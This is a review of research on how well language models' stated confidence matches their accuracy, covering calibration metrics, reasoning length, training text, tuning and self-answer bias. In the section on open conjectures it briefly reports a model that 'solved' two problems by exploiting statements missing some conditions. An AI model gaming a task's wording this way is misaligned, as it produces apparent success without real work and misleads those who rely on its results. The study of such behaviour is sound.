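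Solving more problems does not by itself improve a model's ranking, so the rise in AUROC needs another explanation. GPT-4's AUROC on GSM8K had fallen when the model wrote out its working. For the study's smaller models, reinforcement learning after the training on long examples further improved both measures.

The instruction-tuned models' high confidence also depended on when they were asked about it. In another version of the test, Zeng and colleagues got the answer first and asked the model to assess it in a second turn. The ECE of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME fell from 0.75 to 0.29, and that of the 14B model from 0.76 to 0.42. If the 32B model still solved about 10 percent of the problems, its mean confidence was at most about 39 percent, less than half its earlier level. DeepSeek-V3's ECE fell much less, from 0.57 to 0.50.

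### Whether longer working helps

The AIME comparison cannot isolate the effect of length because reasoning models differ from their instruction-tuned counterparts in more than the length of their working. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied the length within one model, the same R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They cut the working off at a set number of tokens, and if the model was about to stop earlier, they added "Wait" to make it continue. Mei and colleagues instead used low, medium and high reasoning settings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini.

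The results seem to conflict. Podolak and Verma conclude that a model's stated confidence becomes trustworthy only after long reasoning, while Mei and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". The studies used different questions and measures.

| Study | Comparison | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Instruction-tuned and reasoning models | AIME: lower ECE, higher AUROC | SimpleQA: higher ECE in small reasoning models, lower in DeepSeek-R1 |
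| Podolak and Verma | No working and 200 tokens, one model | GSM8K and AIME: AUROC up from 0.59 to 0.73 | Mixed sets: AUROC up from 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Mei and colleagues | Low and high reasoning settings, two models | Only abstract algebra, within a broader set | SimpleQA: higher ECE |

Podolak and Verma used 270 questions, including 99 from GSM8K and 26 from AIME 2024. When the model answered the mathematical questions without reasoning first, it got 27 percent right, and its confidence barely indicated which answers were correct. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 56 percent and the AUROC of its confidence reached 0.73.

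They compared stated confidence with *semantic entropy*, a measure related to agreement among repeated answers. The model answers ten times without written working, another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the spread across the groups measures uncertainty. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.86 on mathematics, and stated confidence came close only after about 3,500 tokens of working. However, the two figures describe different sets of answers. Only 25 percent of the answers behind the semantic entropy figure were right, and written working would often have prevented the mistakes it detected.

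Pooling GSM8K with AIME also makes the AUROC harder to interpret. Suppose a model stated 95 percent confidence on every GSM8K problem and 70 percent on every AIME problem, and got most of the AIME problems wrong. It would get a good AUROC even though its confidence could not separate right from wrong answers within either set. The separate charts for the two sets do show the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers widening as the working gets longer, but they are noisy, with only 26 problems from AIME. The AUROC of Zeng and colleagues is less affected by this problem because all their mathematical problems came from one contest.

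Reasoning should matter less when a question asks for a fact. In Podolak and Verma's tests, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51 to 53 percent, but the AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Because accuracy hardly changed, this result suggests more strongly than the mathematical one that the reasoning itself made confidence more informative.

Results are less favourable on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions limited to those that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once. Zeng and colleagues found an ECE of 0.70 for the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.62 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, with no difference in AUROC. The reasoning model also declined to answer far less often, leaving 76 questions unanswered across SimpleQA and a second factual set, compared with 2,492 for Qwen2.5-32B.

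A model that attempts more questions will attempt more that it cannot answer, which alone could raise its ECE. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared models of the same size on only the questions they had all attempted. The 32B reasoning model was still worse, with an ECE of 0.64 against 0.59. At the larger scale, the reasoning model did better, with 0.32 for DeepSeek-R1 against 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3. They attribute the difference to model size and reinforcement learning, but they cannot separate the two effects, because R1 is larger than the distilled models and also had more reinforcement learning.

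The increase in overconfidence that Mei and colleagues attribute to more reasoning occurred on SimpleQA, where extra reasoning barely improved accuracy, and on questions that the model got wrong at every setting. Averaged over all five sets, though, the higher reasoning settings improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percent and the ECE fell by 5.5 percent.

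The second of these findings can be read as a change in stated confidence, because when every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin and the ECE equals mean confidence. From the low to the high setting, mean confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mei and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought, and they cite a similar finding about people given more time to think.

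Longer working can raise both ECE and AUROC. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 factual questions correctly. With short working, it gives a confidence of 80 percent for every answer, so the ECE is 0.50 and the AUROC is 0.5. With long working, it gives 95 percent for the right answers and 85 percent for the wrong ones. The ECE rises to 0.61 because the model is now more confident in its mistakes, but the AUROC rises to a perfect 1. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error, while Podolak and Verma measured AUROC, so both findings could be true of the same model.

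The evidence conflicts less on mathematics. Both studies with a substantial number of math problems found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better with long working, and the study that found more overconfidence included very little mathematics. But some overconfidence remained. Over all 270 questions, a few hundred tokens of working lowered mean confidence in wrong answers only to about 80 percent, while mean confidence in right answers stayed at about 95 percent.

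Podolak and Verma also looked for the source of the improvement. They gave the working, but not the stated confidence, to GPT-4o-mini, which estimated how likely each candidate answer was to be the final one. The spread of those estimates detected mistakes about as well as the model's stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85. Most of what made the confidence useful was apparently visible in the text, for example in answers the model had considered and dropped. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at 0.57, so they ranked the answers differently.

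### Open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, with a probability for each. It then worked on them until September 1, with access to the literature, computation and parallel copies of itself.

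The researchers removed 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model stated its probabilities, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. The model had "solved" the other two only by exploiting wording that left out some conditions.

For the remaining 87, the mean stated probability was 61.7 percent, equivalent to predicting about 54 solutions. The model found 9, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50 percent.

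| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In this task the model had to predict its success before the main attempt, whereas a model solving a word problem states its confidence after it has an answer and can take its working into account. Failure usually meant that the model found no complete proof, not that it gave a wrong answer with high confidence, as on GSM8K. The study does not show how confident the model would have been in a finished but faulty proof.

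The model also chose the problems. If its estimates contained random errors, a list of conjectures it rated at 50 percent or more would include many that it had rated too highly by chance. The gap of 51 points is therefore probably larger than it would be on conjectures that someone else had picked. The check on success was strict, since a computer verified every solution in the proof language Lean, although some proofs assume geometric results that Lean's library does not yet contain.

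Solved conjectures tended to have higher stated probabilities than unsolved ones (AUROC 0.714). The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are useful for deciding what to try first.

That conclusion depends on very few successes. With nine conjectures solved and 78 unsolved, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. This interval assumes that the results are independent, but five of the nine solutions came from two groups of related problems. The paper also does not specify how much effort the model spent on each conjecture. If the model spent more effort on the ones it had rated highly, that alone could have made its ranking look better.

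## Imitation of confident text and answer formats as an explanation

Xiong and colleagues did not test their suggestion that models imitate the way people express confidence. Applied to math word problems, the argument has three premises:

1. The worked solutions in a model's training text end in a plain answer, with no sign of doubt.
2. A model reproduces the form of the text it learned from.
3. When a prompt asks for a confidence after such an answer, the model writes a number that suits a plain statement, which is a high one.

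If all three are true, the number will be high whether the answer is right or wrong, because a faulty solution ends the same way as a correct one.

The solutions in GSM8K illustrate the first premise. In their format, the solution to the pencil problem would read: "The school buys 7*24 = 168 pencils. After the teachers hand out 96, there are 168-96 = 72 left. Each classroom gets 72/6 = 12 pencils." A last line, `#### 12`, marks the answer so that a program can find it. This format has no place for the writer to express doubt.

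A solution that ends in `#### 12` contains no confidence value, so a model that copied it exactly would stop after the answer. A high stated confidence, such as "98 percent", must come from elsewhere, perhaps from text in which people attach percentages to their beliefs.

### Doubt and certainty in training text

The usual source for claims about training text is Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto's *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023). They counted phrases of doubt and certainty in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites, so they could compare the people who ask with the people who answer. The rows that leave out one phrase are calculated from their counts.

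| Phrases per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five phrases of doubt, such as "I think" and "it could be" | 222 | 436 |
| The same without "I think" | 60 | 134 |
| Seven phrases of certainty, such as "I know" and "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| The same without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

In their answers, people used phrases of doubt about four times as often as phrases of certainty. If models simply copied the tone of human answers, they would probably hedge.

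Zhou and colleagues also report that expressions of certainty are more common in questions than in answers, but this difference comes entirely from "I know". Answers, by contrast, still contain about twice as many phrases of doubt as questions when "I think" is left out. However, in a sample of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, 25 were polite ways to give an instruction or a correction.

The same counts also partly support the first premise. The five phrases of doubt occur about 64 times per thousand answers, so at most about 6 percent of answers contain one. Counting other kinds of hedging would raise that figure, but unhedged answers may well be the norm. But Stack Exchange covers far more than mathematics, and Zhou and colleagues did not count worked solutions separately. The first premise is therefore true of GSM8K by design, and plausible but unmeasured for other mathematical text.

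Their count of percentages in the Pile is the relevant evidence for the third premise. The most common values included 50, 95 and 100 percent, with smaller peaks at other multiples of 5 and 10. Xiong and colleagues liken this pattern to the confidence values that models state. Both tend toward round numbers, but their levels are less alike, because models rarely state 50 percent confidence in an answer to a word problem. The count also includes every kind of percentage, from "100% organic" to "95% confidence interval".

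Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in Stack Exchange posts, after removing uses such as computer code. Only 3 claimed complete certainty, while 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". This sample does not support the idea that models learned to write "100 percent" from people who claimed complete certainty, so the third premise remains a conjecture.

### Training documents behind the stated number

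The second premise is uncontroversial as a general description of language models, since they learn by predicting text, but it is harder to show that a particular confidence value comes from imitation. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence to individual training documents. They mainly used the OLMo models, whose training data are public.

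For each question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and the model's answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence and the number the model gave. They then estimated how strongly each document had influenced the response by comparing how training on the document would change the model with how training on the response would change it. A document counts as influential if the two changes point in similar directions.

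Each question gives 100 pairs of one content document and one confidence document. The result is a ratio:

$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the content document has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence document has more influence}}$$

The ratio was 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, meaning that content documents had more influence in about 44 percent of the pairs. It was 1.42 (about 59 percent) for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 1.16 (about 54 percent) for the older 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Xia and colleagues conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model may be imitating the language of certainty without grounding it in the question.

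That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. Even for the 13B model, content documents won nearly half of the comparisons, and for the two smaller models they won more than half. Leaving the stated number out of the calculation also hardly changed the ratios, which came to 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio does little to explain why a model wrote 0.95 and not 0.6. The questions were mostly about facts and included no math word problems, and the search by shared words would have missed relevant documents with different wording.

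### Predictions of the imitation account

If models imitate people, they should state their confidence in round numbers, and they mostly do. This is weak evidence of imitation, because a model with only a rough estimate of its accuracy might also round it.

If models imitate the confidence of human text, their confidence should also vary by task, because people express less doubt about arithmetic than about taste. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's results fit this prediction, since the models were much more confident on word problems than on movie reviews. The models were also highly confident when labelling names in a sentence, but imitation explains this only if text about such labels is equally free of doubt. The explanation is hard to refute if a new assumption can be added for each task. A better test would measure how often people hedge about each kind of task, then use those measurements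 to predict how the models' confidence ranks across tasks.

The imitation explanation also predicts that base models should already state high confidence, whereas explanations based on post-training predict that overconfidence appears, or at least grows, later. Most of the models in the studies of word problems had been through post-training, so those results cannot settle the question. Xia and colleagues found that post-training generally did not move a model's ratio from one side of 1 to the other, and they suggest that the balance is set before post-training, but their ratio does not measure overconfidence.

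A model that always adds the same kind of confidence score to its answers should give similar scores to right and wrong ones. Some models and prompts produce this pattern, but others clearly do not.

### Training GPT-3 to state other numbers

If stated confidence comes from training text, new training text should change it. In 2022, Lin and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their program generated 21 types of question, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders. They divided most types into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format.

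GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task that involved addition or subtraction. Its accuracy on a sub-task then became the target confidence for every answer in that sub-task. In one example, 57,368 is correctly rounded to the nearest hundred as 57,400, but the target is 19 percent because GPT-3 got 19 of the 100 questions in that sub-task right. In another, GPT-3 subtracts 247 from 4,895 and incorrectly gets 2,352, and the target is 0 percent.

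This produced about 10,000 examples, and the researchers stopped training after about 2,700 because more examples did not help. They kept GPT-3's original answers, so any improvement in calibration had to come from changes in the stated confidence.

They then tested the model on two new sets. "Multi-answer" has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. "Multiply-divide" has harder arithmetic with one correct answer. The table compares stated confidence with token probabilities, the probability of "True" after training on that task, and a constant confidence chosen to suit the training set. The calibration error is the ECE, calculated with the same number of answers in each bin.

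| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant number | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

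On Multi-answer, stated confidence was clearly the best of the four. GPT-3 had a median accuracy of 65 percent across these tasks, compared with 21 percent on the training tasks, so a well-calibrated model needed to state higher confidence than it usually had in training. The trained model did so but was still underconfident.

On Multiply-divide, stated confidence had about the same Brier score as the constant and more than twice the calibration error. These results do not support Lin and colleagues' description of the transfer as good on both sets. A version that used five labels instead of percentages did better on Multiply-divide, with a Brier score of 0.127 and a calibration error of 0.106.

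Five first names, including "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better as confidence labels for GPT-3 than words from "lowest" to "highest". This is hard to explain by simple imitation. Nobody uses "sam" to express a level of confidence, so GPT-3 could not have learned this use from human writing. It learned an arbitrary code for its accuracy on different kinds of question.

Other results look much more like copying. The trained GPT-3 apparently wrote a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in its training examples. When Lin and colleagues trained it on Multiply-divide instead, where targets above 50 percent were rare, its calibration error on Multi-answer rose from 0.164 to 0.407. The model seems to have had too few training examples with the high percentages that Multi-answer required.

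GPT-3 could also learn the task from examples in the prompt, without further training. With 50 examples, it was almost as well calibrated as the trained model. This comparison makes it look slightly better calibrated than it was, because the researchers averaged over its five most likely next tokens instead of using the single number it would have written. They also drew new examples for each question, because with a fixed set the model tended to repeat the confidence in the most recent example.

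The experiment shows that a model's stated confidence depends heavily on the examples it has seen, and that a few thousand examples are enough to make it state low confidence after arithmetic answers. This is what the imitation account predicts. But the experiment does not identify the text from which ordinary models learn to state high confidence, and an explanation based on post-training fits the results equally well.

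It also does not show that GPT-3 learned to recognize its mistakes. Right and wrong answers within a sub-task had the same target, so the model could have done well just by recognizing which kinds of question it found difficult. Lin and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea with a statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On Multiply-divide, it did worse than the version of GPT-3 that used names, with a Brier score of 0.177 compared with 0.127. On Multi-answer, the two were nearly equal, at 0.297 and 0.290. GPT-3 had learned more than these surface features, but it may still have been judging the question more than its own answer.

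### Training on the outcome of each answer

A later method avoids this problem by using whether each individual answer was right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look at the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible confidence value $i$ from 0 to 100. They then train it to reduce

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score the model can expect, given how likely it is to write each number.

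Suppose the model has a probability $\eta$ of being right and always writes $i$. Its expected loss is

$$\eta\left(1-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2+(1-\eta)\left(\frac{i}{100}\right)^2=\left(\frac{i}{100}-\eta\right)^2+\eta(1-\eta)$$

The last term does not depend on the stated number, so the loss is lowest when $i/100$ is as close as possible to $\eta$. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.21 when it writes 70 and about 0.29 when it writes 98. Training with this loss therefore penalizes habitually writing 98, while training on solutions that contain no stated confidence does not.

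Li and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and also tested them on 1,000 problems from GSM8K.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE before | HotpotQA ECE after | GSM8K ECE before | GSM8K ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.190 | 0.128 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0.130 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.293 | 0.213 |

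The training helped much more on HotpotQA than on GSM8K. Llama's ECE fell by 92 percent on HotpotQA and by 33 percent on GSM8K, where Qwen's did not improve. Part of the remaining error could be underconfidence, if the models learned to state low confidence on factual questions that they often got wrong and then did the same on arithmetic that they mostly got right.

However, the training carried over to a confidence format it had not included. When Li and colleagues asked the trained models for high, medium or low confidence, the models still separated right from wrong answers better than the other methods did, with an AUROC only slightly lower than with percentages.

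### Confidence that changes with the answer

The main objection to the imitation account is that some models give noticeably lower confidence for their wrong answers. A model that always gave the same confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, but GPT-4 reached 0.81 on GSM8K with the answer-only prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on competition problems.

The AUROC can be even higher on factual questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence. Measuring confidence by agreement with three further answers gave lower AUROCs, 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time. The scores for stated confidence depend on only nine wrong answers from one model and eight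 from the other, but they are far above what a fixed phrase would produce.

The form of the request still affected stated confidence, which changed by 4 to 8 points on average when Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts.

A defender of the imitation account could reply that people express more doubt about hard questions. A model that copied this habit would state lower confidence on problems that look difficult, and it would get those problems wrong more often. Its AUROC would be above 0.5 even if its confidence did not depend on the particular answer it gave.

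Testing this requires keeping the question the same and changing only the answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did so in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using two 3-billion-parameter models and factual questions. They replaced each model's wrong answers with the correct ones, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and asked the model for its confidence again.

The model tended to be more confident when shown the correct answer in some cases, less confident in others, and about equally confident in others. Its confidence in a given question therefore varied with the answer, but did not reliably track whether the answer was correct. This may be because the wrong answer was the model's own choice, so it had often found the correct one less likely. Both models were also badly overconfident, with ECEs of 0.49 and 0.57 on one of the three question sets, so a model's confidence can depend on its answer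 and still be far too high.

Zhao and colleagues tested only factual questions. Results on mathematics suggest a looser form of imitation, in which a model's stated confidence follows the style of the text before it. GPT-4's confidence on GSM8K varied when it was prompted for only the answer, but not when it wrote out textbook-style solutions. Reasoning models often reconsider their steps as they work, and their confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

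These comparisons also involve different models and problems, so style may not be the cause. One could check by giving a model the same worked solution twice, once with phrases of doubt added, and asking for its confidence each time. If its stated confidence fell even when the solution was correct, the model would be responding to the style of the text rather than the quality of the mathematics.

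## Instruction tuning and judging one's own answer as an explanation

Besides imitation, one explanation of overconfidence is that instruction tuning damages a model's calibration. Another is that a model rates an answer more highly when the conversation presents it as the model's own. These explanations need separate tests because tuning could inflate confidence in every answer, whoever gave it, and a model could favour its own answers even if it were otherwise well calibrated.

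*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests both claims on six open models, two each from Meta (Llama 3.1), Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3). All six have public base and tuned versions. In the paper, "instruction tuning" means all of post-training.

### Base and tuned models on the same questions

The main test used MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers gave the base model and the tuned model the same plain text prompt, which ended in "Answer:". They also gave the tuned model the question inside its *chat template*, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Each time, they read the token probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the answer. The table shows the resulting ECE.

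| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and the template added 0.03. Tuning also made all six models more accurate, so lower accuracy cannot explain the increase. Qwen3 4B got 68 percent right before tuning and 70 percent after. Its mean confidence was at most 72 percent before tuning. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin after tuning, its mean confidence rose to about 94 percent.

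Those estimates assume that the ECE covers only the answer the model chose. The paper describes scoring all four options, but its figures do not fit that description. Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 with the template. At its accuracy of 58 percent, a score averaged over four options could not be that high if their probabilities added up to 1 or less.

The sample was probably only 285 questions, five from each subject, because 15 of the 18 reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. The template's effect on any single model could therefore be chance, although it went in the same direction in all six. The effect of tuning is too large to be chance in most of the models. The comparison cannot show whether the damage in post-training comes from training on sample replies or from the later reinforcement learning, whose reward models may favour confident replies.

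In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models were well calibrated on the math word problems in GSM8K when they answered at once. They were poorly calibrated when they wrote out their working first, even though this helps models solve such problems. Tuned models were also poorly calibrated with written working.

A base model's probabilities are also of little use for judging the answers of a reasoning model trained from it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this with five Qwen3 models and their base versions. Agreement among the reasoning models' repeated answers gave better confidence estimates on every question set, including GSM8K.

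### Stated percentages before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked for a percentage. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. They then compared the probabilities of all the replies from 0% to 100%, corrected each for how likely that reply was without the question, and took the highest. If the model had written its reply freely, it might have given a different number.

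Averaged over the six models, the ECE of these percentages was 0.39 for the base versions, 0.55 for the tuned versions with the plain prompt and 0.61 for the tuned versions with the chat template. Tuning worsened calibration, but the base models' percentages were already badly calibrated, even though their P(True) had an ECE of only 0.10 on the same answers.

All these errors look larger than they would in an ordinary test, because the model rates all four options and three of them are wrong. A model that gave every option the same confidence $c$ would have an ECE of $|c - 0.25|$, which is 0.70 at 95 percent confidence. If the same model rated only its own answers, again at 95 percent, and got 70 percent of them right, its ECE would be 0.25. The ECE of 0.61 is therefore not comparable with those reported for GSM8K.

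Mean confidence can be no higher than 25 percent plus the ECE. That limit is 64 percent for the base models and 86 percent for the tuned models with the template. This gives some support to the imitation account, which predicts overconfidence in base models too, because 64 percent would be far too high when only a quarter of the options are right. But the base models' mean confidence was below the 90 to 100 percent typical of chat models on word problems, so post-training probably accounts for part of the pattern.

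### The same answer from the assistant or the user

To test whether models favour their own answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed who appeared to have given it. In one version, for example, the user asks the pencil problem, the assistant's turn gives the wrong answer, 28, and the user asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the other, the user gives both the question and the answer 28 in a single message and asks about "the answer".

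On MMLU, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's than when it appeared as the user's. The researchers put every option into the assistant's turn, including those the model would not have chosen, so the effect must come from where the answer appears or from the change in wording from "your answer" to "the answer". The study did not test these separately. If the model were mainly trying to agree with the user, it would have stated higher confidence in the user's answers instead.

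GSM8K has no answer options, so the researchers showed a single answer for each problem. The table gives the result for the assistant version minus the result for the user version.

| Model | Stated percentage (points) | P(True) (points) | ECE of stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +30.2 | +17.0 | +0.241 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +17.0 | +36.6 | +0.123 |
| Qwen3 4B | +10.0 | +36.3 | +0.093 |
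| Qwen3 30B | +0.7 | +8.5 | +0.003 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.2 | +16.2 | +0.012 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.6 | +2.2 | +0.009 |
| Average | +10.1 | +19.5 | +0.080 |

The average difference was 10 points, but three models stated much higher confidence in the assistant's answer and the other three hardly changed. Gemma 3 4B's P(True) rose by 16 points while its stated percentage rose by about 1, so its percentages may have been close to 100 in both versions, with little room to rise. This is a guess, because the paper reports only differences for GSM8K.

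OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the effect on MMLU, where its stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher for the assistant's answers. An effect of this size could explain much of a modest gap between confidence and accuracy, but not the 75 points of overconfidence that Groot and Valdenegro-Toro measured in GPT-3.5.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar effect with a different method. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and measured its confidence from token probabilities. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". When the second prompt added no other information, confidence in the first answer should have stayed the same. It was 21 points too high when the answer was visible, but only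 0.1 points too high on average when the answer was hidden.

Some second prompts also contained advice from an invented second model. Across all second prompts, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when the prompt hid that answer and 13.1 percent when the prompt showed it. This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model (31.3 percent hidden, 33.2 percent visible).

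Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was simply copying the visible answer. They gave it the trivial task of deciding which of two numbers is even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its own answer, so it was evidently still processing the question.

A statistical model fitted to Gemma's behaviour on factual questions also closely matched Gemma's behaviour on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The statistical model included terms for the initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible, so its good fit does not show how large the effect of Gemma seeing its own answer is on arithmetic.

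Models may also favour an answer because they find it the most plausible, regardless of who appears to have given it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on general-knowledge and science questions. They varied the answer but always placed it at the start of the assistant's reply, and let the model write only the probability.

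When a model got a question wrong, it stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer. It stated about as much confidence in its own wrong answer as in the correct one. The prompt never told the model whose answer it was rating, so Kim and Kang suggest that the preference may reflect what the model believes rather than the fact that it wrote the answer.

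Across all questions, correct answers got only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and in 46 percent of pairs the two got the same score. Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 11.4 points more than the first alternative form listed in the dataset.

### Whether the user's version is more informative

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it before asking for confidence, which lowered the average ECE of the stated percentages on MMLU from 0.61 to 0.43. They do not report an AUROC, so the percentages may separate right from wrong answers better, or they may only be lower for every answer. A uniform reduction would not help a system choose which questions to answer.

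The Brier scores give a partial answer. When a quarter of the rated options are right and every option gets the same confidence $c$,

$$\text{Brier} = (c - 0.25)^2 + 0.1875$$

where 0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE of 0.677 in the assistant version implies a score of 0.646 if confidence never varied, and the reported score is also 0.646. In the user version, the formula gives 0.319 and the reported score is 0.301. Over the six models, the Brier score fell by 0.195 on average, and a uniform reduction in confidence would account for about 0.190 of that.

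For percentages, then, the user version seems mostly to have lowered the numbers. This is not quite proven, because a wider spread of confidence could cancel out a gain in discrimination in the Brier score. Llama 3.1 70B is an exception to the constant-number pattern. Its percentages were informative in both versions, with Brier scores of 0.250 and 0.228 where the formula gives 0.359 and 0.343. However, changing who gave the answer changed its mean confidence by only 1.5 points.

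The result differed when the models chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1. Qwen3 4B's Brier score fell from 0.476 to 0.060, and Qwen3 30B's from 0.492 to 0.064. A model that always gave the same confidence could not score below 0.1875 here, so in the user version these models' phrases did separate right options from wrong ones.

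These are the two best Brier scores in the comparison, better than any from the much larger Llama model. That is surprising for a model with 4 billion parameters and needs independent replication. Llama 3.1 8B also scored below 0.1875, but the other three models did not. Whether the method improves discrimination seems to depend on the model and the scale it uses.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

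Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked a model for its confidence without an answer to judge. They showed it ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then asked for the answers in a separate prompt. For comparison, they used a quiz prompt that asked for ten answers and an estimate together, and an ordinary prompt that asked for one answer with its confidence.

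The hardest questions came from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by people who have doctorates or are working towards them. The table shows the ECE averaged over GPQA's physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Model | One answer with confidence | Ten answers with estimate | Estimate without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
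| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The two right-hand columns are the fairest comparison because both use one estimate for ten questions. Accuracy was similar under both prompts, so the lower ECE must come from the estimates.

GPT-4o's estimates also followed difficulty more closely without answers. With the ordinary prompt, its mean confidence was at most 87 percent on GPQA physics and at least 92 percent on college biology. Without answers, it was at most 62 percent on GPQA physics and at least 91 percent on college biology. The reduction was therefore not uniform, although Xu and colleagues describe the other two models' confidence as relatively flat.

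The method could worsen calibration on easy questions. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B got about 90 percent of the college biology questions right, but their ECEs rose from 0.04 and 0.01, respectively, with the ordinary prompt to 0.17 without answers, almost certainly because the models were underconfident. The same problem could occur on GSM8K, where current models make few mistakes, but the study included no math word problems.

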